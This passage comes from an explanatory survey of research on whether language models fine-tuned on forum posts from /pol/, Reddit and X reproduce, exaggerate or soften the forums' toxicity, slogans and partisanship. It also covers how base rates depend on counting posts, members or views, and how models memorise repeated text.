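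Schaeffer and colleagues also objected that the original study had no human answers to compare with. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) makes that comparison for 23 models in 13 languages. In every language, the models' answers were more alike than people's, and the difference was statistically significant in 271 of the 299 combinations of model and language. This is good evidence that the narrowing is real, though it concerns general requests rather than forum replies.

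Fine-tuning on a forum adds another stage of training, so it also matters which stage causes the narrowing. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares versions of a model at successive stages with the base model, across 15 tasks. In a version called Think, instruction training on examples written by two other models removed 62% of the base model's diversity. The largest loss at any later stage was 37%, on school mathematics problems. A version called RL-Zero, which skipped the stages responsible for most of the losses, typically kept 94%.

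The losses from instruction training fit the argument for faithful copying well, since the model learned from a narrow set of answers and became narrow itself. If that is the cause, the same kind of training on posts by thousands of different people should broaden it again. The study offers some support for this. Further instruction training turned the collapsed Think model into a version called Instruct, and the loss relative to the base model fell from 62% to 38%. However, the recovery was partial, and the new training data was not forum text.

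### Imitating a person from thirty tweets

The most striking evidence of exaggerated political speech comes from models that received examples in a prompt. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) used posts on X about the 2024 US presidential election. They chose 1,186 users who had each posted at least 50 tweets, and asked models to reply to the tweets those users had answered. They tested a larger and a smaller model from each of three families, Google's Gemini (including its open relative Gemma), Mistral and DeepSeek.

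One version of the prompt gave the model only a number for the user's political leaning, and the other gave it the user's name, profile text and 30 past tweets. The researchers did not fine-tune any of the models. The study therefore shows how chat models imitate people on request, which may differ from how a model behaves after training on a community's posts.

About 5% of the users' own replies were toxic, meaning they scored above 0.6 on Perspective. The models rarely wrote toxic replies when given only a political leaning. They did so more often when given the 30 tweets, and the Google models exceeded the human rate.

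Nudo and colleagues also ranked each generated reply by toxicity against the 30 tweets in its prompt. A reply drawn from the same mixture as the tweets would be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking and would score higher than all 30 about once in 31 times. Most models' replies instead tended to fall in the upper half. The Google models' rankings peaked sharply at the very top, so many of their replies were at least as toxic as the most toxic tweet in the prompt.

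The ranking has a weakness, however, because people may well be ruder when they answer a political opponent than in their other tweets. If so, the users' real replies would also rank high against their past tweets, but the researchers ranked only the models' replies. Also, if all of a user's tweets are very mild, a slightly sharp reply will rank near the top without being toxic. The comparison with the 5% human rate doesn't have this problem, and it showed a clear excess only for Google's models.

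The models also made users sound more partisan. DeepSeek's replies as Republican users took the user's side about 45% of the time when the prompt gave only the user's leaning, and 95% of the time when it included the 30 tweets. For users whose posts were mostly neutral, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. In one example, a model imitating a conservative user replied to a tweet attacking people who refused to vote for Biden. It began with "Exactly!" and then attacked the radical left and Biden, repeating the user's slogans but ignoring what the tweet said.

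Some hashtags, including #MAGA and #kamalaharris2024, appeared 10 to 15 times as often in DeepSeek's replies as in people's. These ratios are based on very few human uses, because the roughly 3,890 human replies contained only 97 hashtags in total. The overall counts are more reliable. The table adds up the figures Nudo and colleagues give for the larger model in each family, for about the same number of replies.

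| Replies written by | Hashtags | Emojis |
|---|---|---|
| The users themselves | 97 | 1,239 |
| Gemini, given political leaning only | 905 | 582 |
| Gemini, given 30 tweets | 279 | 2,698 |
| Mistral, given political leaning only | 885 | 716 |
| Mistral, given 30 tweets | 1,622 | 3,002 |
| DeepSeek, given political leaning only | 2,254 | 1,181 |
| DeepSeek, given 30 tweets | 2,280 | 3,869 |

DeepSeek used over 20 times as many hashtags as people did, whether or not it had seen the user's tweets, so its hashtags must come mostly from what it had already learned about tweets. When given the user's tweets, Gemini used fewer hashtags and Mistral used more. All three models used fewer emojis than people did without the tweets, and two to three times as many with them. The examples clearly encouraged the emojis, but people may also use more emojis in ordinary tweets than in replies. In that case,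 some of the excess would come from accurately copying ordinary tweets when writing replies.

### Does training give slogans extra weight?

Nudo and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to training. They say models reduce next-token error by "giving extra weight to high-salience ideological tokens", because slogans and labels strongly predict the surrounding text. They did not test this explanation, and the standard loss weights all tokens equally.

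When a rare slogan appears, it produces a large loss, and training pushes its probability up strongly. But training also pushes that probability down slightly at every position where the slogan doesn't appear. Suppose the slogan occurs at 1% of similar positions and the model gives it a probability of 1%. In every 100 such positions, the one appearance raises the slogan's score by 0.99 units and the other 99 positions each lower it by 0.01, so the effects cancel. If the model gave the slogan 2%, the downward pushes would outweigh the upward one and its probability would fall.

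Slogans help predict what comes next, and a model will learn that one partisan hashtag often follows another. But the training loss is lowest when the model predicts this at the rate found in the data, so the link between slogans doesn't explain why the model overuses them.

Other causes are more plausible, and several may be at work together. The models had all been trained as assistants, which could have given them a narrow idea of how a partisan or a tweet sounds. DeepSeek's hashtags fit this explanation well. The prompts may also have encouraged the models to make their assigned politics obvious, since both versions told the model to reply "according to your profile". Nudo and colleagues conclude that prompt design did not drive the effects, but comparing two prompts that share this instruction can't show what it contributed.

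The sampling settings could matter too. If the software ran at a low temperature, a hashtag that was already slightly too likely at a given point would become even more likely. Context may also have an effect. Thirty tweets about an election, followed by a political thread, strongly indicate a place for political argument, and a model may continue that argument more consistently than a person would.

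Researchers could separate these explanations with a few more runs in which they give a base model the same 30 tweets as plain text, with no instruction to play a role, and sample at temperature 1. If the excess disappeared, the cause would be the assistant training, the instruction or the sampling. If it remained, the cause would be how the base model processes the examples, and the case that fine-tuned models also exaggerate would be much stronger.

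### What changes when the model trains on real posts

*When Detection Fails* also suggests that a chat model's most visible habits mostly fade when it trains on people's posts. GPT-4o's tweets averaged 210 characters before fine-tuning and 150 afterwards, compared with 140 for people. The original models also repeated words more than people did, and this difference shrank after fine-tuning.

In the same study, before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B used the word "believe" far more often than people did, because it kept opening tweets with "Can't believe". People used the word in many different ways. The model also tended to use "omg" and "ppl" where people wrote "lol" and "u". Fine-tuning reduced these differences. A few thousand varied human posts seem enough to weaken a chat model's tendency to repeat a stock phrase, at least for ordinary tweets.

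Some of the narrowing may survive but be hard to see in single posts. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) compares prompted and fine-tuned models that write replies on X. The fine-tuned models came closer to human text on every measure of similarity, but classifiers could still tell their output from people's. The differences were clearest in how the posts cluster. A model's replies could therefore each look convincing while the whole collection still differs from what people write.

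Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on a political community's posts in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, though their aim was to build models that could answer toxic comments constructively. They took a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model that had already been instruction-tuned and fine-tuned it on about 7,500 pairs of comments and replies from five political subreddits, to teach it how Reddit users write. They then had it reply to 128 comments from those subreddits that Perspective had scored at 0.5 or above.

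The researchers fitted a statistical model to the results from 36 combinations of training data and prompts. Its coefficients imply that the average toxicity score of the replies was about 0.06 for the original model and 0.19 after fine-tuning on the Reddit pairs alone. They also imply that the replies became more varied, with variety (1 minus the average word overlap between replies) rising from about 0.54 to 0.72.

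Higher toxicity together with greater variety looks more like a polite model moving towards the way people argue on political subreddits than a model collapsing into a stock insult. But the study can't show whether the model overshot, because Cima and colleagues did not score members' own replies to the same 128 comments. Replies to toxic comments are probably harsher than the average Reddit reply, so the model's score of 0.19 could be above, below or equal to the members' level.

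A rise in toxicity after fine-tuning may not always reflect the forum's influence. In the same study, Cima and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on replies people wrote to discourage hate speech on Reddit. This raised toxicity to about 0.28 by the same calculation, more than fine-tuning on the political replies did. One possible reason is that such replies often repeat the offensive word they object to, which a toxicity classifier may score as toxic.

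Sampling a fine-tuned model's replies at temperatures of 1 and 0.7, and comparing each set with the members' replies, would help to show where any exaggeration comes from. If the model were more abusive than the members only at 0.7, that would point to the sampling, and the developer could fix it by raising the temperature. If the model were also more abusive at 1, its own probabilities would be wrong. Counting the distinct insults at each temperature would then show whether the model was writing more kinds of abuse or repeating the same few insults.

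## The case that a safety-trained model softens the forum

The training that narrows a chat model's answers before fine-tuning also makes them less likely to contain anger, insults and crude slang. If that effect survives light fine-tuning, a model trained on a hostile forum will write less abuse than the forum's members do. Several studies of social media replies suggest this, but most of them measured how easily a classifier can recognise machine text, which is only loosely related to how much abuse the text contains.

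### How politeness could outlast fine-tuning

The formula for preference training above shows how strong the habit could be. Suppose raters score abusive replies one point below civil ones, and β, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 0.2. The odds of an abusive reply then fall by a factor of exp(5), or about 148. A model that would have written abuse in 8% of its replies would now do so in 0.06%.

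Fine-tuning on the forum's posts has to reverse this. In the simplest case, a single score inside the model sets the odds of abuse, and each training step moves that score in proportion to p − q, where p is the abusive share of the posts and q is the share the model currently predicts. When q is close to zero, each step is roughly proportional to p, so the model relearns abuse faster from a forum where it is common than from one where it is rare. The table shows how much training the model needs to return to half the forum's rate after the same 148-fold cut, relative to the first row.

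| Abusive share of the forum's posts | Model's share after safety training | Training needed to reach half the forum's share |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 0.39% | 1 |
| 8% | 0.06% | 4.8 |
| 1% | 0.007% | 38 |

On this account, softening should fade quickly when a model is fine-tuned on a board like /pol/ and last longest when it is fine-tuned on a mostly civil forum. A short fine-tuning run could bring a model close to /pol/'s rate of abuse, while the same run on the civil forum could leave a model far below that forum's own rate.

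Real models don't control abuse through a single score, though. A model that learns to write "lol" and skip capital letters may also become more likely to swear, because these habits often occur together in its earlier training text. A rare register could then recover much faster than the table suggests. This may be why the chat models in *When Detection Fails* reached human levels of offensive language so quickly.

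### What gives machine replies away

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, had nine openly available models write one-sentence replies imitating particular users of X, Bluesky and r/politics, a subreddit about US politics. Four were base models, and the other five had gone through instruction training or something similar. The researchers then trained a classifier on equal numbers of machine replies and real messages and measured how often it identified the source correctly. Random guessing would be right half the time.

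They compared five set-ups, most of which added something to the one before:

- a plain request for a reply
- a description of the user, which GPT-4o wrote from the user's past replies
- ten of the user's own replies as examples
- relevant past posts by the user
- fine-tuning on the training data

When the models had only the description, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. Adding the ten examples lowered its accuracy by roughly 2% to 6%, and adding the past posts lowered it by a further 2% to 10%. Fine-tuning generally made the instruction-tuned models harder to detect, but it made some of the base models easier. Even with the base models' best set-ups, the classifier's accuracy was mostly between 75% and 85%.

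Pagan and colleagues then had each model write 20 replies to every message and kept the one that a second classifier rated most likely to be human. This usually lowered detection accuracy by another 5 to 10 percentage points, but it was still 70% to 80% after all these steps.

These results partly fit the softening view. The instruction-tuned models began further from human text and gained more from fine-tuning, as one would expect if fine-tuning removed a polite manner. But the base models were also easy to detect, and the largest of them, with 70 billion weights, did no better than the smaller ones, so safety training can't be the only cause. The models had to write a single sentence and the users did not, which may also have helped the classifier, since word count was among the most useful clues on Bluesky and Reddit.

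The study is also a weak test of fine-tuning alone, because the fine-tuned models still received the description, the examples and the past posts. The comparison measures only what fine-tuning adds to an already detailed prompt, and a model that had learned a forum's manner from ten examples might gain little from fine-tuning.

### Does the toxicity gap run towards politeness?

Pagan and colleagues trained another classifier on measurable properties such as word length, emoji count and a toxicity score to find out which features distinguished the two kinds of text. Toxicity was among the most useful features for nearly all the models on all three platforms. In the best set-ups, it became less prominent on Bluesky but rose into the top three on X and Reddit.

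That ranking doesn't show whether the models were more or less toxic than people, and a rise in toxicity's rank doesn't show that the gap widened. If the models' hashtags and emojis become more human while their toxicity stays the same, toxicity will matter more to the classifier because the other clues have weakened. The best set-up included fine-tuning for some models but not others, so the ranking can't show what fine-tuning did to the toxicity gap.

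*The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), a related study, cites an earlier version of the same research for the finding that language models, especially assistants, use "considerably less toxic language than humans". Pagan is an author of both studies, so the statement probably reflects the data accurately. It gives the direction of the gap but not its size, which could be anywhere from a tenth of the human rate to nearly all of it.

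The detection accuracy doesn't supply the missing figure. With equal numbers of human and machine replies, the best possible classifier is right (1 + d)/2 of the time, where d is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. An accuracy of 75% implies a distance of at least 0.5, which is very large. Toxicity can account for only a little of that. If 8% of people's replies were toxic and none of the model's were, a classifier that checked only for toxic replies would be right 54% of the time. A classifier that is right 70% to 80% of the time must rely mostly on other differences, including small differences in tone between replies that nobody would call toxic.

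Bouleimen and colleagues showed 203 people pairs of Reddit conversations, one real and one written by either GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B, and asked which was human. The models had instructions to behave like Reddit users but no example posts. People chose correctly 66% of the time when GPT-4o had written the fake conversation and 56% when Llama had, so the Llama conversations were nearly indistinguishable from real ones.

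Of the participants who did best, 82.5% said style had helped them. Many described the machine conversations as too polite, too formal, and short of slang and swearing. About 19% mentioned a lack of personality or too much agreement with other users. The softening view predicts these faults, although the topics included food, health and sport, where real users probably swear less than on a political forum. The models had not been fine-tuned, so the results show how a chat model writes at the start, but not whether these faults remain after fine-tuning.

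### What light fine-tuning changes

In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, researchers gave Qwen3 8B, a chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba, three earlier exchanges by an X user and asked for that user's next reply. Before fine-tuning, the model's replies showed significantly more positive emotion than people's did. The researchers suggest that such models may lean towards "ideal" communication and miss the errors and inconsistencies of real posts.

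They then fine-tuned the model with one pass through 5,000 examples of political conversations, separately for English and German. The best classifier for each language sorted replies into human, prompted and fine-tuned. The table gives its F1 score for each category, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

| Replies | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.65 | 0.67 |
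| Model with prompt only | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.64 | 0.69 |

The classifier identified prompted replies easily and confused fine-tuned replies with human ones more often, though it still did far better than chance (about 0.33). The study found the excess of positive emotion in the prompted model. Fine-tuning probably reduced it, because the fine-tuned model was closer to people on a combined measure of topic, emotion and sentiment. The study did not measure toxicity, so it only indirectly supports the idea that politeness survives fine-tuning.

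The same group ran a different experiment in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (Münker, Schwager and Rettinger, 2026). They fine-tuned a small instruction-tuned Llama model with three billion weights on replies by very active X users. They scored each generated reply and the user's real reply for several qualities, including offensive language, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. For offensive language, a correlation of 1 would mean that the model was offensive exactly where the user was, and 0 would mean no relationship.

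| Quality, in English replies | Correlation with prompt only | Correlation after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Hate | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Irony | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Fine-tuning made the model better at being offensive where these users are, which is evidence that it had learned something about when they become hostile, and not only their slang. However, the figures for hate varied widely between samples, and the German ones were too unstable to interpret.

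A correlation also doesn't show whether the model is as offensive as the users overall. If the model's offensiveness scores were always half the users' scores, the correlation would be 1 even though the model was much too polite. Münker and colleagues also removed messages shorter than 32 characters before training, which would exclude many one-line insults. A model trained on the remaining messages could match them perfectly and still be milder than the users.

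Pagan's group and the researchers who built the reply dataset both sampled at a temperature below 1, which, as shown above, can make a rare register rarer even without safety training. If a model has learned a forum's 8% rate of abuse exactly and each reply is a single choice, the abusive share falls to 4.5% at Pagan and colleagues' temperature of 0.8. At the 0.6 used for Qwen3, it falls to 1.7%, and the top-p setting of 0.9 then removes abuse completely. These figures are rough because real models generate one token at a time, but a low rate of abuse under such settings is not good evidence that safety training has survived.

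### How one model can soften and exaggerate

These results seem to conflict with those of Nudo and colleagues, whose models overused hashtags and in some cases wrote more toxic replies than the users they imitated. Those were chat models too, so model type alone doesn't explain the difference. The amount of community text seems to matter more, since the same models rarely wrote toxic replies until they were given some of the user's tweets. In Bouleimen and colleagues' experiment, the models were given no example posts, and their output came across as polite.

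Prompting a model with thirty tweets may also affect it differently from fine-tuning it on thousands of posts. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, but it strongly hints at a role, which a chat model can overplay. Fine-tuning penalises overplaying, so it should leave the model's rate of toxic language somewhere between its low starting rate and the forum's. Exaggerated toxicity would be more likely with prompting, or with sampling settings that favour a stock insult.

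The kind of language counted probably matters most. Safety training penalises insults and threats, but there is no particular reason for it to penalise slogans, hashtags, emojis or agreement with one's own side. Suppose members write 80 insults and 30 slogans per 1,000 replies, while the model writes 40 insults and 90 slogans. The amplification ratio is 0.5 for insults and 3 for slogans, so a researcher counting insults would report that the model softens the forum, and one counting slogans would report the opposite.

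The two effects may be linked, because a model that has learned to avoid insults may use slogans instead to sound like an angry partisan. That could help explain why DeepSeek overused hashtags in Nudo and colleagues' study without exceeding people's rate of toxic replies. None of these studies tested the link. A test could compare base and safety-trained versions of a model on the same threads to see whether the version with fewer insults uses more slogans.

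### A base model trained for a long time on a toxic board

The softening argument applies only to models that have had safety training. A base model without it, fine-tuned for a long time on /pol/ and sampled at a temperature of 1, should write toxic posts about as often as the board's users do. If it wrote far fewer, the cause would have to be something else, such as incomplete fine-tuning.

The experiments described earlier meet only some of these conditions. GPT-4chan comes closest, but nobody has published its rate of abuse next to the board's. Taori and Hashimoto did measure a rate for GPT-2, after much less training and with top-p sampling, and it was well below the training data's. GPT-2 had no safety training, but the same shortfall in a chat model could easily be mistaken for an effect of safety training.

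A fair test would fine-tune a base model and its safety-trained counterpart on the same posts, with the same number of passes, and score how extreme their replies to held-out threads are at several points during training. Llama 3.1 8B exists in both versions, and Pagan and colleagues used both. If safety training softens the forum, the safety-trained version should start out far less extreme than the base version and catch up slowly. If it is still behind when further training no longer improves its predictions, the softening lasts. If the two meet early, safety training only delays the forum's influence, and a developer could overcome the delay by training for longer.

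Pagan and colleagues could provide a first answer without training any new models. They already calculated a toxicity score for every reply, so comparing each model's average, with and without fine-tuning, to the real users' average would show how large the gap was on r/politics and whether fine-tuning closed it.

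## Whose rate counts: posts, members or readers

The comparisons so far have counted posts, so a member who writes a hundred posts counts a hundred times as much as a member who writes one. Fine-tuning weights members the same way, so a model that copies a subculture corpus perfectly will write like the forum's posts taken together, which may be far from how the typical member writes.

Suppose that 3% of a forum's members write 33% of its posts. Of these heavy posters' posts, 60% are extreme, against 5% for everyone else. The extreme share of all posts is

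0.33 × 60% + 0.67 × 5% = 23%

The average member's extreme share gives each person the same weight:

0.03 × 60% + 0.97 × 5% = 6.7%

A model that writes extreme posts 23% of the time has an amplification ratio of 1 if the base rate is the share of all posts that are extreme, but 3.5 if it is the average member's rate. Weighting each post by how many people see it gives a third base rate.

| Base rate | Extreme share | Ratio for a model that copies the posts exactly |
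|---|---|---|
| All posts | 23% | 1.0 |
| Average member | 6.7% | 3.5 |
| Readers, if extreme posts get half as many views as others | 13% | 1.8 |
| Readers, if extreme posts get twice as many views as others | 38% | 0.6 |

The same model could thus seem to amplify, copy or soften the forum, depending on which row of this table people use. Part of the disagreement between the three views may come from people using different rows.

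Unequal posting alone doesn't make the overall rate of extreme posts differ from the average member's rate. If heavy and light posters both wrote extreme posts 10% of the time, both rates would be 10%, however few people wrote most of the text. The rates differ only when heavy posters are more extreme, and the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that a few people write most of the posts.

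### A few accounts write much of the text

According to the Daily Herald's *Most political tweets you see are from a small group of users*, a Pew study found that 10% of American adults on Twitter wrote 97% of the tweets that mentioned national politics. *Census of Twitter users* found that 10% of South Korean users posted 80% of all content, political or not. The University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026) reports that 10% of users produce over 90% of online political content.

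The phrase "funhouse mirror" in Sherwood News' *The online “funhouse mirror” distorting everyone’s reality* comes from a 2024 paper by Robertson and colleagues at New York University. According to Sherwood News, they concluded that a small, vocal minority distorts people's view of what is normal online.

For *Understanding the Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2023) collected 2.2 billion comments from January 2020 to June 2021. They called an account abusive if at least one of its comments scored above 0.9 on Perspective's severe toxicity scale. Abusive accounts made up 3.1% of accounts but wrote 33.3% of all comments.

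The example above uses those two proportions, but its 60% and 5% are invented. The real abusive accounts wrote 559 million comments, of which 14 million, or 2.5%, counted as toxic. The typical abusive account posted six toxic comments in 18 months.

Part of the concentration comes from labelling an account abusive if even one comment crosses the 0.9 line. Suppose each comment on Reddit had a 0.1% chance of crossing it, whoever wrote it. Someone who wrote 10 comments would have a 1% chance of being labelled abusive, and someone who wrote 1,000 would have a 63% chance. The labelled accounts would then have written far more than their share of comments, even though all users were equally toxic.

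Kumar and colleagues sorted 489,000 abusive accounts into three groups, and the heaviest posters were the least toxic. The table gives the median account in each group.

| Group | Share of these accounts | Comments written | Toxic share of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional abusers | 72% | 521 | 2.4% |
| Moderate abusers | 24% | 144 | 7.2% |
| Serial abusers | 4% | 25 | 18% |

If every account matched its group's median, an average of 4.2% of each account's comments would be toxic, but only 2.8% of all the comments would be. A model trained on these comments would be milder than the average member, the reverse of the invented example.

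The size of the gap across all of Reddit is harder to determine. Kumar and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.01 between how much accounts post and how toxic they are. That suggests a small gap, but even a weak correlation can produce a sizeable one when a few accounts write thousands of comments. Their counts are not enough to determine it, because they counted a comment scoring above 0.8 as toxic only if the same account had another above 0.9. Accounts that post little are less likely to meet that condition, so the method would exaggerate any gap.

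Political forums may be closer to the example. Pew Research Center (2019) found that 64% of the people who tweeted most about politics rated the other party very coldly, compared with about half of those who tweeted about it less. This gap is in the same direction as the example's, but it is a modest difference in attitudes, while the example assumes a twelvefold difference in what people write.

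### How many members are toxic

The share of members who post toxic comments is easy to confuse with the member rate, which is the average member's toxic share. In the example, ordinary members write extreme posts 5% of the time, but after 20 posts each, about 64% of them will have written at least one.

The answer also changes with the threshold. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses the Reddit data at five thresholds on the severe toxicity scale.

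| Cut-off | Accounts with at least one comment above it |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.1% |
| 0.8 | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 20.6% |
| 0.6 | 29.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.1% |

A separate Reddit study, summarised in PeerJ's *Assessing the toxicity of Reddit comments*, used its own classifier and definition and found that 13.28% of users published toxic comments. The claim that only 3% of Reddit users are toxic therefore depends on one strict test.

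Lee and colleagues surveyed 1,090 Americans, who guessed on average that 43% of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments. This was too high even against the most lenient cut-off. In the first of the three studies, participants guessed that those users produced 38% of Reddit's content, close to the real 33%. In the second, they were good at recognising which comments the classifier had marked as toxic, so they had not simply misunderstood the definition. They seem to have judged the volume of content fairly well but greatly overestimated how many people produced it.

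Someone reading a fine-tuned model's output could make the same mistake. If a developer generates 1,000 posts and counts each as a separate member, the example forum will seem to have about 230 extremists, even though the model has reproduced the forum's mix of posts accurately. In the forum itself, 1,000 members would include only 30 heavy posters, and the rest would write an extreme post occasionally.

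Even a perfect member rate would leave out people who never post. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, recruited 520 Americans to discuss politics in six private Reddit communities for four weeks. Only 331 of them wrote anything. Silent participants were more likely to see the discussions as toxic and disrespectful. Among those who did write, people who saw the discussions as more toxic tended to write more. A corpus of these discussions would therefore omit many of the people put off by hostility, while including many comments from people who tolerated it. However, most comments were very mild, so the experiment is better evidence of who stays silent than of how extreme the remaining posts become.

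### What the /pol/ archive contains

The /pol/ dataset, the earlier test case, shows how much depends on how people collect a corpus. The archive holds about 3.4 million threads, and Papasavva and colleagues gave each post with text seven Perspective scores. The 37% toxic share comes from the general toxicity score. At the same cut-off of 0.5, 35% of posts were insulting and 33% were profane.

The 2.3% of posts with no text have no score. If the 37% refers to scored posts only, counting the blank ones as non-toxic lowers it to about 36%.

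4chan deletes old threads, so the researchers' software checked the list of active threads every five minutes and copied each thread once it had become inactive. About 6% of threads were gone before they could be copied, apparently because volunteer moderators had removed them for breaking the rules. If the missing threads held 6% of all posts and 60% of those posts were toxic, the board's full rate would be 38.4% instead of 37%, so the loss of whole threads probably matters little here.

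*Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), an earlier study of the board, explains that janitors can also delete individual posts. Posts they deleted while the thread was still active would be missing from the final copy, and the dataset gives no way to count them.

The 37% is a rate for posts, and nobody can turn it into a rate for members because the board's poster IDs link posts only within one thread. One person who posts in fifty threads looks like fifty people. A few users sign their posts with a password-based code that carries over between threads, but they wrote well under 1% of the posts and may not be typical.

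A model trained on the whole archive also learns more from busy days than from quiet ones. The board averaged about 112,300 posts a day but received 390,000 on the day of the 2016 US election.

### Choices that change the rate before training

A developer can unintentionally change a forum's base rate by choosing which posts to collect. Leaving out deleted threads changes the rate little on /pol/, but could change it a lot on a strictly moderated forum. If 10% of the posts people write are abusive, and moderators remove 60% of those and 1% of the rest, 4.3% of the surviving posts are abusive. A corpus copied as soon as posts appear would then have more than twice the share of abusive posts of one collected a month later. The later corpus is closer to what the community allowed than to what its members wrote.

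Filtering posts by score, the balance of upvotes and downvotes, can raise or lower the share that are abusive. Suppose 8% of posts are abusive. If members vote abuse down, so that the filter keeps 40% of ordinary posts but only 20% of abusive ones, the share falls to 4.2%. If members vote abuse up and those two percentages are reversed, it rises to 14.8%. Votes may also affect who keeps writing. Oswald and colleagues found that participants whose earlier comments had received net upvotes commented more afterwards, so even the unfiltered posts may over-represent what voters like.

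Cutting long threads short removes the later posts, where arguments may have become heated. Suppose a thread has 300 posts, and 10% of the first 50 are abusive and 20% of the rest. The whole thread's rate is 18.3%, but a developer who keeps only the first 50 posts gets 10%. There is some evidence that abuse clusters in this way. Kumar and colleagues found that when abusive accounts answered a toxic comment, 23.3% of the exchanges brought another toxic comment, though such accounts are usually toxic in only about 3% of their comments. Cutting threads also reduces the weight of the subjects that members argue about longest.

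Automated posts can add abuse that no member wrote by hand. One of the spikes in toxicity that Kumar and colleagues found on Reddit, in August 2020, came from an automated campaign against a bot meant to encourage kinder language. The /pol/ dataset ends before GPT-4chan's bots posted on the board, but a later archive would include their replies unless someone removed them.

Researchers also drop posts that their tools handle badly. Kumar and colleagues left out comments shorter than 15 characters or longer than 300, comments not in English, and communities marked as adult-only. These choices make sense for measuring toxicity, since classifiers are less reliable on very short and very long text. Applied to a training corpus, the same length limits would remove both one-word insults and long technical answers.

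A cap on posts per author deals directly with unequal posting. Suppose the example forum has 1,000 members and 10,000 posts, with the 30 heavy posters writing 110 posts each and the other 970 members writing about seven each. The developer keeps a random selection of each author's posts, up to the cap.

| Maximum posts per author | Posts kept | Extreme share |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 10,000 | 23% |
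| 50 | 8,200 | 15% |
| 20 | 7,300 | 9.5% |
| 7 | About 6,900 | 6.7% |

Capping each member at seven posts gives everyone nearly equal weight and makes the corpus match the average member's rate, but it discards about 3,100 posts. These include heavy posters' useful posts, which on a technical forum may be the best answers on the site. Weighting members instead of deleting their posts would avoid that loss.

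To cap how many posts each person contributes, the developer needs to know who wrote each post. On /pol/, 95% of posts carry a poster ID, which would let the developer cap posts per person within each thread but not across the whole board. On any forum, a person with several accounts could exceed the cap.

### Which unit suits which purpose

Posts are the right unit for testing whether fine-tuning itself amplifies extreme content. Training pushes the model to match the posts in the corpus, so any departure from their rate of extreme content comes from the model, the training or the sampling. Posts are also a suitable unit for simulating new comments, for instance to estimate how many abusive ones a moderation team would have to handle. The comparison posts must go through the same collection steps as the training posts. If the developer limits the number of posts per author in only one of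 the two sets, a model that matches its training data will look too mild or too extreme.

Members are the better unit when the model stands in for people, as when a researcher asks it what a community thinks. This is one of the main concerns in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media* (Iyer, 2025), which discusses *The Tip of the Iceberg*, a preprint arguing that the most outspoken users mislead researchers as well as the public about what the silent majority thinks. A cap on posts per author reduces this problem among people who post, but only something like a survey can recover the views of those who don't.

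An average over members counts someone with five posts as heavily as someone with five thousand. Among Reddit's abusive accounts, 1.3% posted only toxic comments, and many of these had written just a handful, so the average counts them as 100% toxic on very little evidence. Requiring a minimum number of posts makes the average steadier but leaves out newcomers and people who tried the forum once and left.

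Views are the natural unit for questions about exposure, such as what a newcomer would come to see as normal. A count of people reached can give a very different impression. Posts by Russian trolls reached up to 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election but made up only about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *What Public Discourse Gets Wrong About Social Media Misinformation*. *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) identifies three common misperceptions, one of which is that average exposure to problematic content is high.

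The same contrast exists on Reddit, where 55.2% of accounts commented in a thread that contained a toxic comment, although 0.8% of comments were toxic. A developer who wants a model to reflect what a typical reader sees should match the share of views that go to abusive posts, not the share of readers who see any abuse, since nearly every regular reader sees some.

Few forum archives include view counts, however, so developers would have to use stand-ins such as scores or reply counts. Both reflect only the people who reacted, so a post that made many readers quietly leave would look as if hardly anyone had seen it.

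## Whether repeated slogans, copypasta and slurs come out more often than they went in

Most forums contain some repeated text, such as a rant that hundreds of members paste, a notice that a moderation program posts under every removed thread, and a few common slogans and slurs. A model fine-tuned on the posts will write some of this text too, but it is less clear whether it will write it more often than it appears on the forum.

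### Four kinds of repeated text

A model would almost never write a hundred-word copypasta word for word by chance, so if it does, it has memorised the text. However, members often change a name or a phrase when they paste, and the model may learn a blend of the versions. Studies of memorisation mostly miss such near-copies because, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), most count only exact matches, commonly 50 tokens long.

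Automated notices, such as ban messages and moderator templates, differ from each other only in details like the username. *Retracing the Past* (2025) found that models frequently reproduce this kind of highly structured text. But such text can also be easy to guess. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) removed every exact copy of 1,000 memorised sequences from a model's training data and trained the model again. The new model could still complete a significant fraction of those sequences word for word. If a model fine-tuned on forum posts writes a standard removal notice, it may therefore have been able to do so before fine-tuning. Researchers can check this by giving the starting model the same prompts.

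A model doesn't need to memorize a repeated post to learn a slur. It learns the slur from thousands of different sentences, as it does any common word, so the training loss is lowest when the model uses the slur as often as the members do. The closest evidence is the tweet experiment in *When Detection Fails*, where fine-tuned models swore at nearly the human rate. But copypasta can still make a slur too frequent. If a slur appears 4,000 times in a corpus and 1,500 of those are in copies of one post, a model that writes that post too often will also write the slur too often.

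### Ten copies and a thousandfold increase

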